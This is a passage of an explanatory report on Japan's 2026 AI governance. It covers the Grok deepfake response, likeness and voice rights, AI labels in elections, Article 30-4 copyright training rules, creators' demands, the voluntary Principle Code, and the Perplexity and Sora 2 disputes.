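Some trade sites nevertheless described the episode as the first use of naming. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Japan AI Regulation 2026*, for example, relied on another website, MailMate, for the claim that Japanese authorities had announced a "naming action" over sexual deepfakes. The news reports of Onoda's statement do not support this. She publicly identified X, which may have put some pressure on the company, but she was explaining a request that was still open. The Cabinet Office's July 2026 summary of the Act, in *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026), listed investigation, guidance, advice and information, but did not mention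 naming or any case in which officials had used it.

Grok did change, but Japan's request was probably not the main reason. xAI, which develops Grok, announced on the evening of 14 January that it had stopped users from editing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis, according to The Star's *Probe into Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). This was two days before Onoda's announcement. Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026) reported that Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines had restricted access to Grok. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), had opened a formal investigation on 12 January into whether X had met its legal duties, and kept it open after X announced the changes.

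X's changes also show why the gap in Japanese law on creating sexual deepfakes matters. According to Bernama's *Irish AI Minister Voices Concerns About X's Grok Tool* (2026), X said it would block users from generating images of people in bikinis or underwear where doing so was illegal. It separately told the Irish government that it had stopped Grok from removing or reducing people's clothing anywhere in the world. Pressure in other countries thus gave Japan some protection, because the worldwide restriction would cover Japanese users. But if X applied the bikini and underwear restriction strictly according to local law, Japan would have a weaker claim to it than a country that punishes creation.

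### Likeness, voice and election images

Civil law may cover more than criminal law. In April 2026 the Justice Ministry set up an expert panel on the unauthorised use of people's likenesses and voices in generative AI. Both Diet committees had asked the government to consider how to deal with AI uses that infringe publicity rights, which let celebrities control the commercial use of their names and images. No statute sets out these rights, but the Supreme Court recognised them in 2012.

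The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japan ministry panel says voices 'legally protected' from AI-assisted misuse* (2026) reports that the panel's draft guidance treats creating and publishing sexually explicit AI images of real people as highly likely to infringe their likeness and other rights, because it damages their dignity. This reasoning does not depend on fame, obscenity or whether the body is real, so it would help the colleague as well as the actress. It is less clear whether the panel meant to include someone who creates an image but never publishes it.

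Much of the draft concerns voices, which no law or court ruling in Japan explicitly protects. The panel thought that using AI to imitate a voice actor or singer can infringe the right of publicity even if the voice is only similar. Examples would include posting an AI version of a singer performing someone else's song to earn money, and advertising an AI service on its ability to reproduce voice actors' voices. A human impressionist would not infringe as long as the audience did not mistake the performer for the real person.

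The panel broadly approved the draft on 27 July. A victim who establishes an infringement can demand compensation or the removal of a post, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Panel Backs Liability for Unauthorized AI Use of Voices* (2026). But the guidance does not bind the courts, and the victim still has to find the image, identify who made it and pay for a lawsuit. This is much more realistic for a celebrity with an agency than for a 13-year-old.

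In July 2026, the Diet also passed an election law that requires people to label AI-generated images and videos they share on social media during campaigns, and forbids users and platforms from spreading false information about candidates. It takes effect in March 2027, before that spring's local elections. The authorities cannot penalize those who ignore it, and Japanese media have questioned whether it will work, according to The News International's *Japan enacts new election law mandating AI labels on social media* (2026).

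## Copyright: AI training without permission and the creators' objections

The creators' main complaint is about Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, which the Diet added in 2018, before the AI Promotion Act. Within limits, it lets developers copy books, pictures, songs and news articles to train AI without asking or paying the owners. Creators wanted the government to narrow it, or at least to make developers disclose what they copied.

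### What Article 30-4 permits

Article 30-4 lets anyone use a work for a purpose other than enjoying the thoughts or feelings expressed in it or letting someone else enjoy them. People enjoy a novel by reading it, and a developer that copies a million novels to calculate which words tend to follow one another is not reading them. The article lists data analysis as one permitted use. It covers companies as well as universities, and copyright owners have no general right to opt out.

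The use must also not go beyond what the purpose requires. A developer may keep the copies it needs for training, but it cannot rely on the article to put the same novels online for people to read.

Finally, the article does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, given the nature and purpose of the work and the circumstances of the use. The usual example is a developer copying, without paying, a database that its owner sells for data analysis.

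Different rules apply to what a trained model produces. An output can infringe copyright if it is similar to an existing work and relies on it. Similarity means sharing creative expression, not just a subject, idea or style. Reliance means drawing on the earlier work rather than resembling it by chance.

### The Agency for Cultural Affairs' reading

In March 2024 the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright, published a government council's interpretation of these rules. The interpretation does not bind the courts, but creators' groups and industry bodies were still citing it in April 2026.

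A single use can have two purposes, and Article 30-4 does not cover the copying if a developer wants both to analyse works and to have the model reproduce their creative expression. This could apply to someone who tunes a model on a small set of works so that it will output parts of them, or to an AI search service that retrieves news articles and repeats their wording. If a model produces near copies very often, that is some evidence that the developer intended it to.

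The Agency reads the exception for unreasonable harm fairly narrowly. It does not count an artist's loss of commissions to a model that produces pictures in a similar style, because copyright does not protect style. It is stricter about developers that get around technical blocks, such as a robots.txt file, which tells automated crawlers which pages not to access. If the block and other facts suggest that the owner plans to sell the material for data analysis, copying it may fall outside Article 30-4. A developer that knowingly collects works from pirate sites is also more likely to be held liable for infringing outputs.

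### An invented case: one illustrator's portfolio

Suppose an illustrator posts 300 drawings online, and a developer copies them along with billions of other images to train a general image model. Article 30-4 probably permits the copying, because the developer is looking for patterns across the whole collection. The illustrator would have a better case if she sold her drawings as a training dataset and blocked crawlers.

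A hobbyist then tunes the model on her 300 drawings alone. The copying may still be legal if he wants only her style, with its thin lines and pale colours, but he needs permission if he wants the model to reproduce her characters or compositions. In practice it is hard to tell which he wants, because one person's drawings often share details that go beyond style, and the hobbyist may not admit his aim.

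Finally, a customer uses the tuned model to make a book cover that is almost identical to one of the drawings. The illustrator would probably win a case against whoever publishes it, because the similarity is obvious and her drawing was in the training data, which supports a finding of reliance even if the customer had never seen it. She could ask a court to stop sales and award damages. But she has little chance of stopping the general training, which is what many creators object to most.

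How much the illustrator needs to know about the training data depends on her claim. At the 23 April meeting of a government panel on AI and intellectual property, Yoshiyuki Tamura, a law professor on the panel, explained that Japanese courts infer reliance from similarity, although evidence of access makes the inference stronger (minutes in 内閣官房 [Cabinet Secretariat], *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第12回）*, 2026). The illustrator could therefore sue over the cover without seeing a list of training data, but to challenge the tuning, she would first have to find out that it had happened.

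### What creators asked for

Critics connect this problem to the AI Promotion Act because the Act names copyright infringement as a danger in Article 3(4) but does not require developers to disclose their training data. The Yomiuri's editorial on the bill also called for the 2018 change to be reconsidered. Narrowing Article 30-4 would have required amending the Copyright Act, but the AI bill could have included a disclosure requirement.

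Creators' groups largely agreed on disclosure, but their other demands varied:

- **Newspaper publishers.** Their association told the panel that some AI companies ignored robots.txt, hid the identity of their crawlers or obtained articles through other businesses, according to 内閣官房's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第11回）* (2026). It argued that companies had little reason to buy licences while they could collect articles without one. If foreign companies in particular did not improve, it wanted legislation quickly.
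- **Book and magazine publishers.** They accepted that AI has to learn from existing works, but wanted developers to license them and pay. They also wanted courts to infer infringement more readily and to hold developers liable as well as users. In their view, lawsuits were rare because individual creators could not bear the burden of bringing one.
- **Record companies.** They asked for records of what developers had copied, where they had found it and when. They were open to legal duties if voluntary disclosure failed.
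- **Actors and voice actors.** In November 2024 the Japan Actors Union and two industry bodies called for consent before anyone trains AI on a performer's voice, and for labels on AI voices. They also opposed AI voices in anime and dubbing. Most of this concerns rights in a voice, which a change to Article 30-4 would not create.
- **Anime and manga.** In October 2025 the Association of Japanese Animations, the Japan Cartoonists Association and major publishers called for permission before training as well as before output, along with disclosure and payment.

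Before the October 2024 general election, the actors' union asked political parties whether Japan should amend the law that allows training without permission. Komeito, then in the governing coalition, replied in *生成AIについての公開質問状に対する回答について* (2024) that the law already required permission for some uses. It did not commit to an amendment, but said it would consider the EU's approach, which lets owners opt out of commercial training. It also wanted an AI law with comprehensive rules on high risks to life and human rights. The AI Promotion Act, which Komeito voted for seven months later, does not contain such rules.

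In *生成AIについての公開質問状への回答* (2024), the Japanese Communist Party said an amendment was plainly necessary. In its reply to the union (2024), Reiwa Shinsengumi argued that the law should treat training and output as one process, because most developers collect data to make commercial products. The party also called for prompt discussion of opt-outs, compensation for copyright owners and penalties for companies.

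Reiwa supported its answer with a survey of 26,891 creators by Arts Workers Japan, an association for people in the performing arts. Of those who responded, 93.8% were anxious about AI infringing rights or causing other harm, and 58.5% feared losing work. The party did not explain how the association had recruited them. If they volunteered, people already worried about AI were probably more likely to take part. The survey therefore shows that many creators were worried, but the proportion among all creators may not be 93.8%. It also did not measure how much work anyone had lost.

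### The case for keeping the rule

Defenders of Article 30-4 base their argument on what copyright protects. Tatsuhiro Ueno, a law professor at Waseda University and a member of the panel, has argued in his academic work that owners earn money from people enjoying their works. On this view, copying that gives nobody that enjoyment takes nothing that copyright reserves for the owner.

The AI company ABEJA, speaking for 11 start-ups on 23 April, went further and argued that during training a creative work deserves no more protection than measurements or footage from a fixed camera. It also compared generative AI to a photocopier, arguing that a user who copies a protected picture is at fault and that nobody expects the manufacturer to add safeguards. The comparison is weak because a photocopier user has to supply the picture. Someone using an image model may only have to type a character's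 name, because the developer has already trained the model on pictures of that character.

Toshiko Takenaka, another law professor on the panel, favoured light rules for developers and strict enforcement against infringing outputs, according to the December 2025 minutes in 内閣官房's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第10回）* (2025). She worried that heavier duties would discourage American AI companies from working with Japanese manufacturers, since Japan's market was already shrinking. The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, warned in April that developers would go where the law was predictable and train less on Japanese data. Neither gave figures to support these predictions.

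The book publishers' best counterargument is that AI output could replace the works it was based on and leave no money for new ones. This could happen even if no single output was similar enough to infringe. By Ueno's reasoning, this would be ordinary competition, which copyright has never prevented. The two sides therefore disagree about whether copyright should protect creators' incomes from competition on this scale. Courts cannot settle this question by applying the existing limits more carefully.

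Licensing could provide some of the money. In December 2025 Disney agreed to let OpenAI's users make videos with its characters, and Koji Okumura, a law professor on the panel, welcomed the deal because users would not have to fear a lawsuit. But Yohei Sadoshima, who runs an agency for manga artists and novelists, told the same meeting that no Japanese content company had Disney's bargaining power. Kensaku Fukui, a copyright lawyer, said Disney could use the threat of a lawsuit in negotiations. In Japan, Article 30-4 weakens that threat when the dispute is about training. Japanese copyright owners can still sell permission to output their characters, or access to data that developers cannot easily collect.

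### The Principle Code

The government's main response to the demand for disclosure was the Principle Code, a voluntary code on transparency and intellectual property for generative AI businesses. The Japan Association of New Economy asked in January 2026 which article of the AI Promotion Act it rested on. Okumura had already suggested an answer in December: the code gave examples of how businesses could put Articles 3(4) and 7 into practice. The revised draft of August 2026, *生成ＡＩの適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コード（仮称）（案）*, refers only to the Act's general aims. It asks companies for three kinds of disclosure:

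| Who receives the information | What the company discloses | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, through the company's website | An outline of the model, its training data, its crawlers and its measures to protect intellectual property | None |
| Owners who are taking or preparing legal action | Whether the training data came from a website they specify | They must give reasons and promise to use the answer only for the stated purpose |
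| Users who have made something with the AI | Whether the training data came from a website showing similar content | They must supply the output and the prompt, and promise not to use the answer to start legal proceedings |

The code is voluntary and works on a "comply or explain" basis, so a company that accepts it must either follow each principle or give reasons for not doing so. Companies that accept it notify the Cabinet Office, which publishes a list of them but does not check what they have written. Fukui had called the first draft voluntary in two senses, since a company could ignore the code, or accept it and then avoid following its principles by giving reasons. He wanted legal minimum requirements for transparency and respect for robots.txt, which he thought the government could introduce through orders under copyright law.

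The public consultation on the first draft drew 2,161 comments. At the April hearings, the creators' groups supported the code but doubted that foreign companies would follow it. CODA, an anti-piracy body for the anime, film and publishing industries, wanted companies to check whether a particular work was in their data, including inside videos. The Business Software Alliance wanted the government to delete both procedures for individual requests, arguing that a model does not store its training data, so nobody can trace an output back to a single web address.

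That argument does not settle whether companies could answer the requests in the table. Checking whether a crawler was sent to a website is much easier than tracing an output to its source. When a panel member asked, ABEJA acknowledged that companies could technically disclose whether a site's main address was on a crawler's list. But it said that records linking individual pages to training data generally did not exist, and that judging each request would burden small companies.

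The panel approved the revised draft on 18 August, as recorded in 内閣官房's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第13回）* (2026). Most of the changes favoured industry. The new text states that the code is not legally binding and that companies need not reveal trade secrets or security information. It excludes many systems built for a single client and asks people not to criticise a company simply for withholding some items. A footnote confirms that owners can ask about a website but not about a particular work, which rejects CODA's request. The government also dropped a passage suggesting that participating companies might gain advantages in public programmes. In creators' favour, the revision removed an exception for open-source software, and officials told the panel that cost alone would hardly be an adequate reason to refuse a request.

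The Business Software Alliance welcomed the revisions. Shimbun Akahata, the Communist Party's newspaper, complained in *生成ＡＩ規制骨抜き* (2026) that the government had watered down regulation and neglected the protection of rights. The government adopted the code on 25 August, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* (2026).

Companies could file from 26 October, and five filed on the first day, including Google, SB Intuitions and ABEJA. *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Google and ABEJA said they would not answer owners' questions about individual web addresses. The code allows this if they explain why, but the illustrator would need those answers to find out whether a company had copied her portfolio. A company can therefore join the code and still refuse the requests that matter most to individual creators, though five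 filings are too few to judge the code as a whole.

Officials told the panel in August that legislation might follow if experience showed a need. The government's June 2026 intellectual property plan proposed stronger civil remedies and collective enforcement of rights, according to *Japan’s 2026 IP plan moves AI copyright, piracy battles into growth strategy* (Sekiguchi, 2026). Collective enforcement might help creators who cannot afford to sue alone. The 2026 amendment outline, however, adds no copyright duties.

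### The Perplexity lawsuits and the Sora dispute

Japanese courts have had few chances to test the existing limits. In August 2025 the Yomiuri sued Perplexity, an American AI search company, in the Tokyo District Court for about 2.2 billion yen. Nikkei and the Asahi Shimbun sued later that month for 2.2 billion yen each. The newspapers accuse Perplexity of copying their articles and using them in its answers without permission. In April 2026, with the litigation still under way, Atsushi Okada, a lawyer on the panel, described it as one of Japan's few cases against AI companies.

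These lawsuits are mainly about search answers, so they may not settle whether general training is legal. If Perplexity's answers repeat the creative expression in the articles, Article 30-4 would not cover the copying under the Agency's reading. Perplexity might still argue that its use was minor, since Article 47-5 lets search services show small parts of works. If the answers only restate facts, the newspapers' copyright claim is weaker. A victory for the newspapers would support the government's argument that courts can enforce the existing limits, but it would do little to help the illustrator whose work was used to train a general model.

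The dispute over Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, concerns both training and output. After its release in September 2025, users made videos featuring well-known anime characters, and OpenAI initially expected copyright owners to opt out if they objected. The Cabinet Office asked the company not to infringe copyright. CODA demanded that it stop training on its members' works without permission, and argued that Japanese law generally requires prior consent. OpenAI promised owners more control over the use of their characters.

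CODA was still dissatisfied in April 2026. It told the panel that it had been in talks with OpenAI over Sora 2, and compared its dealings with American developers to a Little League baseball team playing a Major League one. It also complained that foreign companies were reading Article 30-4 too broadly, arguing that training is illegal if the developer also wants the model to reproduce the works' expression. This is consistent with the Agency's reading, but CODA would have to prove what OpenAI intended. Frequent videos of recognisable characters would help to prove it, although users' requests could account for some of them.

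Where the training took place may matter even more. Copyright law is territorial, so if OpenAI copied the works on servers in the United States, a court would probably apply American law to the copying. Narrowing Article 30-4 therefore might not have prevented the training, though Japanese law could still apply to infringing videos that reach viewers in Japan.
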